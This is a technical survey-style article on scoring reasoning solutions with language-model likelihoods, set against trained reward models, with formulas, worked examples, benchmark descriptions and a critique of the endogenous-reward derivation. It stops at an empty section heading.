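# Language Model Likelihoods as a Training-Free Reward Judge, Compared with Trained Reward Models on Reasoning

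## How token probabilities become a score, and what the score is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing tokens from these probabilities one at a time. The model can also compute the probabilities for text that somebody else has written, such as a finished solution to a mathematics problem. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that, when the model is given the problem and the solution, some average of the solution's token probabilities can serve as a grade. A language model used this way, with no training for judging, is a likelihood judge.

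The standard way to score a response is with a trained reward model. Developers use the score either to pick the best of several responses or as the signal in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score well. Training a reward model requires labels, which can be people's preferences between pairs of answers or marks showing which solutions are correct. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that a trained reward model may pick up surface features of its training set and then fail on other material. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song) adds that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the model whose responses it scores.

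Scoring solutions with a language model's probabilities requires no labels beyond those already used to train the model. If these scores rank solutions as well as a trained reward model does, much of the labelling and training becomes unnecessary. Reasoning is a hard test for this method because next-token prediction doesn't directly optimize for correctness, so a fluent but wrong solution can score higher than an awkward but correct one.

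### Tokens, logits and probabilities

For each position in a text, the model computes one number per entry in its vocabulary of V tokens. These numbers are the logits. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(j \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{\ell_k}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the part of the response before position t, and ℓ_j is the logit of token j. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the network to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Li and colleagues note that developers use this objective twice, first on huge quantities of web text and then on smaller collections of good responses.

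A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain token and negative for any other, about −0.7 for a probability of one half and −2.3 for one tenth. Researchers use logarithms because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can be very small. If a response has a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its probability is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −35.7, which is easier to handle.

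Scoring an existing text takes a single pass through the network. The model receives the prompt and response together and produces a probability distribution at every position, and the judge looks up the probability of the token at that position. Because the scorer doesn't generate any text, it can be a different model from the writer. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026), a small model writes every word of a solution, while a large one only scores the small model's candidates.

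A model's token probabilities depend on how far its training went. A base model has learned only to continue text, while a post-trained model has been trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards for verifiably correct answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names the president, then continues with loosely related text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B names George W. Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

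A "training-free" judge may still be a post-trained model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Du and colleagues use. Nobody trained it for that role, but its probabilities reflect its developers' post-training, which may have included a great deal of information about which mathematical answers are correct. Li and colleagues also use "base" more broadly than usual, to include models fine-tuned on good responses.

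### How a trained reward model gets its score

A trained reward model usually starts as a language model too. Its makers add a small linear layer that takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response and turns it into one number, r. They then need data that say what the number should be. In the commonest setup, each training example consists of a prompt x, a response that a person chose and a response that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, takes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another to depend only on the difference between their scores. Fitting the reward model means minimising

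$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If both responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 3 points, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it is behind by 3, the loss is 3.05, so training pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 4.5 means little unless it is compared with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

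For reasoning, the label can be correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is right. Each solution carries a label c, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[c \log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)\big]$$

where q is the model's predicted probability of correctness. In the usual implementation, Lambert explains, the model makes this prediction at every token and all the tokens of one solution share its label. A blunder in the middle of a solution that happens to end at the right answer thus counts as correct. A process reward model (PRM) avoids this by applying the same kind of loss to each step, with a separate label for each.

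Step labels are expensive. For the benchmark in *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, assigned three to each solution, added up to two more when they disagreed, and still had to discard about 30 percent of the solutions for lack of agreement. Several teams generate step labels automatically instead. For Math-Shepherd, an early PRM, a language model continued from each step many times, and the label was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. This is cheaper, but Zheng and colleagues object that the labels then depend on which model wrote the continuations, and that models often reach right answers through wrong steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also count the costs of training, scoring at the time of use and long-term maintenance.

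Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) put these types into one notation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, a step reward is nonzero only where a step ends, and a token-level reward can be nonzero anywhere. A likelihood judge produces a number at every token, and its user can add those numbers up over a step, a solution or only the answer. The scores below differ mostly in that choice.

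### Six scores

Write the response as y, with n tokens. The **sequence log-probability** is the sum over all of them:

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum of token log probabilities is the score most closely tied to theory. The endogenous reward that Li and colleagues derive from a model's logits adds up to this sum, apart from a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. The practical drawback is that a longer response scores lower unless its tokens are individually much more predictable, because each token adds a negative number or zero.

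Dividing by the number of tokens gives the **length-normalised** form:

$$\bar{S}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means a higher average, so the two measures rank responses identically. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the crude penalty on length, although Chegini and Feizi find that longer reasoning steps then tend to score higher than short ones. Every token still has equal weight, so the word "therefore" counts as much as a digit that determines whether the solution is correct.

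**Answer confidence** discards nearly all of those votes. Du and colleagues split a solution into its reasoning, r, and its final answer, a, which in competition mathematics usually stands in a marked box. If the answer has m tokens, the score is their mean probability:

$$C(y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} p(a_k \mid x, r, a_{<k})$$

The score is the mean of the token probabilities, without logarithms, so one improbable token lowers it less than it lowers the probability of the whole answer. For an answer with three tokens of probability 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50, the mean is 0.82, while the product, which is the probability of the whole answer, is 0.49. The score applies only to responses with an identifiable short final answer, which rules out essays and most code.

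Du and colleagues argue that answer confidence moves towards the ideal reward, 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, as models improve. On a closed-ended problem, a solution is correct exactly when its final answer is right, and they assume that a model with stronger reasoning puts more probability on correct solutions and less on incorrect ones. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it, because the formula conditions the answer's probability on the reasoning before it. If a solution has wrongly argued that x = 12, the model may well give 12 a high probability in the answer box. Answer confidence measures how firmly the reasoning leads to its own conclusion. It tracks correctness to the extent that bad reasoning leaves the model less certain of the answer, and how often that happens has to be tested.

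The **verdict probability** comes from a question put to the model after the solution. With q standing for a prompt such as "Is the answer correct?", it is

$$J(y) = p(\text{“Yes”} \mid x, y, q)$$

Some versions use the probability of a plus sign or another agreed token, and the question can follow a single step instead of the whole solution. The formula does not include the probabilities of the solution's own tokens, so odd wording does not directly lower the score. But the score depends on the model having learned to answer questions about correctness, and Du and colleagues suspect that ordinary models have had little practice at this compared with solving problems.

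**Self-certainty**, which Kang and colleagues introduced, ignores which tokens the response contains, except as context, and measures how peaked the predicted distributions are:

$$K(y) = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score at a position is 0 if each token has probability 0.25, 0.43 if the probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The score rises mainly because of the three unlikely tokens, since the logarithm of a small number is large and negative. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the score depends mainly on how small the probabilities of the other tokens are, and hardly at all on the exact probability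 of the most likely one. Kang and colleagues justify the measure by proving that a small training step in favour of a token also raises self-certainty at that position, provided the token was already likely.

The **contrastive score** takes two models. It is the large model's log-probability minus the small model's, and Chegini and Feizi compute it with length-normalised values:

$$D(y) = \bar{S}_{\text{large}}(y) - \bar{S}_{\text{small}}(y)$$

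The subtraction removes what the two models have in common. Stock phrases add almost nothing to the score because both models predict them easily, while a step adds a lot if the large model predicts it well and the small one predicts it badly. The remainder is meant to reflect the large model's extra competence.

All six differ from LLM-as-a-judge, in which someone prompts a model to give a mark out of five, name the better of two responses or criticise a solution line by line, and then reads what it writes. The verdict probability is the most similar to this method because it relies on the same kind of question. But a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will both usually write "Yes", so the difference is lost in the written verdict. Whole-number marks also produce ties, which Du and colleagues name as one reason written judging does poorly when many candidates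 compete. However, a judge that writes can work through the mathematics before giving a verdict, while a likelihood judge has a single pass over the text.

### A worked example

Suppose a large model scores two solutions to the same problem, with invented numbers. Solution A is correct but uses an unusual method. It takes 40 tokens, with a mean log-probability of −0.60. Solution B is wrong but reads like a textbook. It takes 25 tokens, with a mean log-probability of −0.30. The tokens of the final answer have a mean probability of 0.97 in A and 0.80 in B. When a question is added to the prompt asking whether the solution is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B. A small model gives the same texts mean log-probabilities of −1.00 for A and −0.35 for B.

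| Score | A (correct) | B (wrong) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 40 × (−0.60) = −24.0 | 25 × (−0.30) = −7.5 | B |
| Length-normalised log-probability | −0.60 | −0.30 | B |
| Answer confidence | 0.97 | 0.80 | A |
| Verdict probability | 0.70 | 0.40 | A |
| Contrastive score | −0.60 − (−1.00) = 0.40 | −0.30 − (−0.35) = 0.05 | A |

Self-certainty is missing from the table because computing it requires the full distribution at every position, and the example gives only the probabilities of the tokens that occur.

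The sequence log-probability and its length-normalised form are both higher for B, the wrong solution. By the raw sum, B is about 15 million times as probable as A. Part of that gap is due to length, but A still scores lower after dividing by length because its tokens are less predictable on average. Answer confidence is higher for A because it is computed only from the end of the solution, which excludes the unusual wording. The contrastive score includes that wording but is still higher for A, because A is far less predictable to the small model than to the large one, while B's phrases are almost equally predictable to both.

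Different invented numbers could just as easily reverse the table. If B made an error early on and followed it with correct algebra, it could easily still have an answer confidence of 0.99. The example does show that "the model's likelihood" can mean several different quantities. All five rows could come from the same large model (with a small one's help in the last), and evidence that one of the scores works is weak evidence for the others. When a paper reports that likelihoods beat a reward model, the first thing to find out is which likelihood it used.

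### Earlier uses of the idea

Using token probabilities to judge quality predates the current papers. GPTScore (2023) prompted a model with an instruction naming a quality, such as fluency, and scored a text by the average log-probability of its tokens under that instruction. A year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions, then computed the probability the same models assigned to each answer being true, which they called P(True). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For example, about 80 percent of the options they gave a probability of 80 percent were right. P(True) worked better when the model was given many of its own attempts before assessing one of them.

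Later work went in two directions. Some researchers kept the yes-or-no question but began training models to answer it. *Generative verifiers* (2024) uses the probability of "Yes" from a model trained to verify solutions. *P(Yes)* (2026) uses the probability of "Yes" to guide a search over complete answers, with both ordinary models and models trained for decisions. The same formula can therefore be applied to a trained or an untrained judge. Other researchers kept using untrained models but computed different scores from them, including answer confidence, self-certainty and the contrastive score. Chegini and Feizi adapted the contrastive score from contrastive decoding, a text generation method that scores each token by the difference between a large and a small model's log-probabilities.

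### Three benchmarks

Most direct comparisons between likelihood judges and trained reward models use one of three benchmarks, which test different abilities.

**RM-Bench** (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a judge one good and one bad response to the same prompt, and the judge has to score the good one higher. The prompts come from chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so that a judge cannot succeed by recognising the stronger author. In one chat item, replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes a correct account of Schrödinger's cat wrong. A trained reward model gave the correct version 4.48, the wrong version 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. To measure how much style affects the scores, RM-Bench includes every response in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions, which makes nine pairings per prompt. "Normal"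 accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the good response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the bad one does. Random guessing would score 50 percent on each measure. The overall figure gives the four domains equal weight, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes from the official scoring code, so mathematics makes up a quarter of it.

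The labels "easy" and "hard" assume a judge that prefers long, well-formatted text. The correct mathematics solutions average 319 tokens in the concise style and 720 in the Markdown style, and each additional token lowers a response's sequence log-probability. A judge that uses this score therefore tends to favor the shorter response, and should do better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

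**RewardMATH** compares ten solutions to each problem instead of two. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, and supplies one correct solution and nine wrong ones for each. The judge gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, which would happen 10 percent of the time by chance. The paper also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and is about 0.29 for random ordering. It criticizes the mathematics part of RewardBench, an older benchmark, for pairing a terse human solution with a single machine-written one, so that a judge could identify the correct solution by its style. In RewardMATH, the correct solution is a rewrite by GPT-4, according to *AceMath* (2024), and the wrong ones come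 from a range of models. This reduces the difference in style but doesn't eliminate it. A likelihood judge is sensitive to such differences, and if the rewrites happen to be less predictable than the wrong solutions, its accuracy can fall well below 10 percent.

**ProcessBench** is about locating an error. The judge reads a solution divided into steps and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Its 3,400 solutions, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models, answer problems that range from grade-school arithmetic (the GSM8K set) to olympiad mathematics. Zheng and colleagues compute one accuracy on the solutions that contain an error and another on those that don't, and combine them in an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

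$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{wrong}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{wrong}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

A judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 100 percent on correct solutions and 0 on those with errors, so its F1 is 0. The average step counts give a rough chance level. Solutions have about five steps on GSM8K and nearly nine on OlympiadBench, one of the two hardest parts, so guessing uniformly among the steps and "no error" would earn an F1 of roughly 16 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on OlympiadBench. Flipping a coin at each step is worse, because it would accept a correct five-step solution only once in 32 tries.

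Whole-solution scores are of little use on this task. In Omni-MATH, one of the benchmark's two hardest parts, 52 percent of the solutions that reach the right final answer contain a wrong step, and confidence in the final answer cannot show where it is. The judge needs a score for each step and a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. For a probability of correctness, the obvious cut-off is 0.5, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses with a trained model. A mean log-probability has no obvious cut-off, and choosing a good one takes labelled examples. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with two trained PRMs that return an unscaled number for each step. They used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark itself.

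## The proof that a language model's logits contain a reward function

Unlike most of the other scores, the sequence log-probability has a formal derivation. Li and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the next token is equivalent to an established method for inferring rewards from behaviour. They conclude that every language model already contains a general-purpose reward function, the endogenous reward. The equivalence holds, but how well the reward reflects quality depends on an assumption about the people who wrote the training text, and that assumption is hard to defend for a web corpus.

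### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state s_h is the prompt plus the first h − 1 tokens of the response, and the action a_h is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the transitions are deterministic. The process ends after at most H tokens. A policy gives each action a probability in each state, so a language model is a policy, π(a | s).

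Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward that would explain a record of what experts did. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, for example, all behaviour is optimal. Li and colleagues use the maximum-entropy version of the method, which assumes that experts maximise their total reward plus α times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Such an expert writes each response with a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), so it doesn't always write the best one. With α = 1, a response worth one point more is 2.7 times as likely.

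Given n recorded responses, the method looks for the reward r that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i,a_h^i)\;-\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of what the experts wrote. The second is the best result any policy could achieve under the same reward, where ℋ is entropy. Adding the same amount to every reward raises both terms equally, so a good solution has to favour what the experts wrote over what they could have written instead.

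The second term usually takes the most computation. *rePIRL* (2026), a method that learns a reward for multi-step reasoning from expert solutions, trains a policy alongside the reward and samples from that policy to approximate the equivalent quantity. Li and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the objective.

### Why this is next-token prediction

The rewriting needs two quantities. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the best total of reward and weighted entropy available afterwards. V(s) is the best total available from state s onwards:

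$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

A standard result is that the optimal policy for this kind of problem is a softmax of Q:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

A language model computes its probabilities with the same formula, using its logits in place of Q. The resemblance alone proves little, since most neural classifiers end in a softmax. The proof needs a further step. Adding a token leads to exactly one new state, so Q(s_h, a_h) equals r(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1}), and therefore

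$$r(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

This formula is the inverse soft Bellman operator. It recovers the reward from Q, which allows the search for a reward to become a search for Q. The expensive second term of the objective is just V(s₁), averaged over prompts. For one recorded response, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})\big]-V(s_1)$$

Nothing remains to be earned after the last token, so V is zero there, and V(s₁) equals the sum of V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1}) over all positions. Subtracting that sum removes every V(s_{h+1}) and leaves

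$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_h)\big]=\alpha\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

The right-hand side is α times the quantity that next-token training maximises. A network that predicts the corpus as well as possible therefore also solves the inverse reinforcement learning problem, and its logits are the Q-function.

Two other groups have found the same connection. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves it for supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains on example responses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives a family of objectives that add a penalty to next-token training, which ties each token's log-probability to the change in V. When the penalty's weight is zero, the objective is ordinary next-token prediction.

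### A three-token example

Suppose a model with α = 1 scores a response of three tokens. The logits and values below are invented.

| Token | Logit Q | V before the token | V after the token | Log-probability (Q − V before) | Reward (Q − V after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Second | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | | | | −1.7 | 2.3 |

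The two totals differ by 4.0, which is V before the first token. The 6.0 and the 3.0 each enter the rewards once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In general,

$$\hat r(y)=\alpha\,S(y)+V(s_1)$$

where S(y) is the sequence log-probability. V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. Suppose that another response has log-probabilities of −2.0, −0.1 and −0.4, and that V is 1.0 after its first token and 5.0 after its second. Its token rewards are 1.0, −4.1 and 4.6. Its totals are −2.5 and 1.5, again 4.0 apart. The first response wins by 0.8 on either measure.

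The rewards of single tokens are harder to interpret. In the table, the least probable token has a reward of 2.0, while a more probable one has a reward of −2.5. This is partly because adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If every logit at the second position rose by 10, the first token's reward would fall to −12.5 and the second's would rise to 12.0, but no probability would change. Both versions of the network would therefore have the same next-token training loss. The total reward is 2.3 in both, so the ambiguity is harmless for whole responses.

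The arbitrary offset in the logits is no longer harmless in the version that Li and colleagues ran, which gives early tokens more weight because they influence later ones. On RM-Bench, the weight of token h is 0.93^(h−1), with a floor of 0.03 that it reaches after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel. The first response in the example scores 1.78 and the second 1.17. Adding 10 to the logits at the first response's second position lowers its score to 1.08, which reverses the ranking without changing any probabilities. The offsets in a trained network are probably less arbitrary than this, but nothing in the proof determines them. The proof covers the unweighted sum, while the benchmark results come from the weighted one. The equivalence in *Beyond Imitation* also holds only without discounting, and in that paper's training experiments with discount factors from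 0.93 to 1 on four models, a factor of 1 (no discounting) worked best.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about how good the endogenous reward is. Both assume a true reward r* and an expert policy π_E that is optimal for r* under entropy regularisation. The trained model π̂ approximates π_E with error ε, the largest gap between log π_E and log π̂ for any token in any context.

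Theorem 1 concerns preferences between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both the true reward and the endogenous reward imply a probability that one response is preferable to the other. The theorem limits the difference between these probabilities:

$$\big|P_{r^\star}-P_{\hat r}\big|\le\frac{\alpha H\varepsilon}{2}$$

The model's log-probability for a response of H tokens is off by at most Hε, so the difference between two such responses is off by at most 2Hε. The reward scales this difference by α, which makes the error at most 2αHε. The logistic function that turns reward differences into probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4, so the resulting probability is off by at most αHε/2.

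Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once αHε/2 reaches 1. For a response of 500 tokens and α = 1, ε has to be below 0.004. This means that where the expert gives a token a probability of 0.500, the model must give it between 0.498 and 0.502. To guarantee the right ranking when the true preference is 60 to 40, ε must be below 0.0004. Because ε is a maximum, it also covers tokens that hardly anyone would write. If a model gives one of these a probability of one in a million, where the expert's is one in a billion, ε is at least 6.9. Existing language models are unlikely to come close to meeting the requirement.

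Choosing a small α doesn't help, because it shrinks the rewards along with the bound. At α = 0.01, a difference of 10 in log-probability between two responses produces a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. The bound is a worst case, and errors at different tokens will often offset each other, so the endogenous reward could still rank responses well. But the theorem gives no reason to expect this at realistic response lengths.

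Theorem 2 is about using the reward for training. It compares the original model π̂ with a policy π_RL that maximises the endogenous reward, and bounds how far each falls short of the expert in true reward:

$$\text{shortfall of }\hat\pi\;\lesssim\;H^2\varepsilon,\qquad\text{shortfall of }\pi_{RL}\;\lesssim\;H\varepsilon$$

The squared length comes from compounding errors. An imitator can err at any of the H tokens, and each error can lead to contexts that the expert never visited, where the imitator may lose reward on all the remaining tokens. The second bound avoids this because it depends only on the endogenous reward's error in scoring a complete response, which grows by at most αε per token.

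This theorem is more informative than the first. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward per token lies between 0 and 1, so a 500-token response can earn at most 500. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the constants in their proof limit the shortfall of π_RL to 100. The corresponding limit for the original model is about 17,700, far above the largest possible shortfall of 500. Both figures are upper limits, so the smaller one for π_RL doesn't prove that it does better than the original model, whose actual shortfall may be much smaller than its limit.

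### Every model is optimal for its own likelihoods

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training on the endogenous reward would bring no further improvement, because it would return the same policy. The policy from the first round, π_RL, is already optimal for the reward it was trained on, and it is also optimal for the reward read from its own logits, which the second round would use.

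The same reasoning applies to the first round. By construction, the original model is optimal for its own endogenous reward under the entropy-regularized objective used to derive that reward. The first round changes the model only because Li and colleagues define π_RL without the entropy term.

Without entropy, the objective is to maximise the expected value of α log π̂(y), plus a constant. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best policy always writes the most probable response. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves the single-token version of this result and calls the tendency triviality bias, because it pushes a model towards stock phrases in open-ended writing. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable response. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4.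 If A has ten equally likely continuations and B has one with probability 0.9, the most probable response starting with A has a probability of 0.06, and the most probable one starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

Practical training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence from π̂ with weight β, the optimal policy is proportional to

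$$\hat\pi(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

which is a sharpened copy of the original. With β at one ninth of α, two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at 0.98 and 0.02. The order of the responses never changes. Training of this kind can still improve a model, but only if its most probable responses are better than the ones it typically samples.

That isn't guaranteed, partly because a sum of log-probabilities favours short responses. *Beyond Imitation* tests this on instruction-following tasks. Four fine-tuned models were trained further with their own log-probabilities as the reward, and GPT-4o compared the results with the models they started from. The further-trained models did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, with win rates between 40 and 51 percent. Subtracting the log-probabilities of a half-trained checkpoint from the reward, which largely removes the length effect, raised the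 win rates to between 55 and 67 percent.

The more basic difficulty is that the derivation works equally well for a bad model. Suppose every author in a corpus believes 7 × 8 is 54. A model trained on their writing will give 54 a higher endogenous reward than 56, and this is the right answer for inverse reinforcement learning, because that reward explains what they wrote. Even a network with random weights is optimal for its own log-probabilities. The equivalence alone therefore does not show that the reward is good. That depends on the training data being near-optimal demonstrations, which Pan and colleagues list in their survey as a condition of the result.

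### Whether a web corpus is an expert demonstration

For ordinary pretraining, the assumption is very demanding. For every prompt, how often people write a response must rise exponentially with its true reward. Better responses must therefore be more common than worse ones, by a factor determined by the difference in their rewards.

People write to persuade, entertain or sell, as well as to be correct. A model of all this text learns the mixture, and the reward recovered from it may not belong to any individual writer. Wulfmeier and colleagues favour the inverse reinforcement learning view, but they describe pretraining data as in a certain sense less optimal and less representative of preferred behaviour. Reasoning has an additional problem, because web text often gives a mathematics problem and its final answer but omits the steps between them (*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based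 Pretraining*, 2025). For many problems, the corpus therefore contains no demonstration of the reasoning that a judge would have to score.

The assumption can fail even when most authors are right. Suppose that 90 percent of people answer a question correctly, spread evenly over a thousand different wordings, while the other 10 percent all write the same wrong sentence. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.09 percent, and the wrong sentence has 10 percent. With α = 1, the endogenous reward is 4.7 points higher for the wrong sentence than for any correct one. This happens because the reward compares exact strings, and the probability of the correct answer is split among its many wordings.

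Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how informative such rewards are by measuring their rank correlation with standard measures of task performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Rewards from plain next-token training had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 on summarisation, translation and GSM8K arithmetic. Adding their penalty and mixing some of the model's own outputs into training raised the correlations to between 0.41 and 0.65 on summarisation, 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on GSM8K. The near-zero correlations for plain training are evidence against the endogenous reward, but not decisive. They cover whole validation sets and so pool responses to different prompts. V(s₁) varies between prompts, which adds noise to the correlations, but it is the same for two answers to one question and wouldn't affect a choice between them. The models were also small, with at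 most 3 billion parameters.

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation but object that the reward measures statistical likelihood instead of sound deduction, a problem they call mimetic bias. To correct this, they add a term that measures how far the model's predictions stray from a consensus of its own successful solutions. Like the value terms in the example above, this term is a difference between successive states, so without discounting it cancels over a complete response. Any change in which complete responses score highest must therefore come from the discounting or from a separate loss they add to training.

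### Defending the assumption

The assumption is much more plausible for curated data. If a model trains on solutions that competent people wrote or someone has checked, a high probability means that an answer resembles good work. Wang and colleagues, who also identified triviality bias, provide the best evidence for this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Math on 45,000 mathematical solutions, which raised its average on six benchmarks from 19.1 to 44.1. Reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model's length-normalised log-probabilities as the reward then raised it to 48.9. So a likelihood reward can improve a model that has learned from good solutions, although most of the total gain came from fine-tuning on those solutions.

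This defence makes the method less attractive, because somebody has to select or check the good solutions, which is a form of labelling. Li and colleagues come close to accepting this when they propose moving existing preference data into pretraining or fine-tuning to make the model a better judge. The labels then shape the reward through the language model instead of a separate reward model.

Prompting is another way to narrow down the experts. A web corpus contains competent authors along with everyone else, and a suitable prompt may lead the model to predict the competent ones. Li and colleagues have some evidence of this. On a set of preferences from different fields, the endogenous reward picked the preferred academic answer 77 percent of the time when the prompt described an academic setting, and 30 percent when it described entertainment. But those preferences are largely about style,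 and a model can recognise academic prose without being able to tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

It also helps that mistakes tend to be more varied than right answers. If a thousand people solve an equation, those who get it right all give the same answer, while the rest give many different wrong ones. A model of the whole group could then give the right answer more probability than any single wrong one, even if few of them were experts. I think this is the most promising argument for raw web text, but it applies to the probability of an answer summed over all the ways of reaching and wording it, whereas the endogenous reward is the probability of one exact response.

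Other researchers who start from expert solutions still train a separate reward. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do so because they argue that fine-tuning imitates experts instead of optimising anything. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also classes both pretraining and fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, the direct copying of recorded actions, and gives reasons for learning explicit reward models. The equivalence proof doesn't refute this position, because copying the experts and inferring their reward from the logits use exactly the same information. A separately trained reward can add information by learning from the model's own failed attempts, which next-token training on a fixed corpus never includes.

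Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that a model trained on its own reward may amplify its biases and reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest occasional corrections from people or rule-based checks. The public record lists only the original version of their paper, from June 2025. In a footnote, they describe their experiments as initial and promise more. In those experiments, their method had a higher average score on RM-Bench than four trained reward models, and reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics.

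## Ranking pairs of responses on RM-Bench

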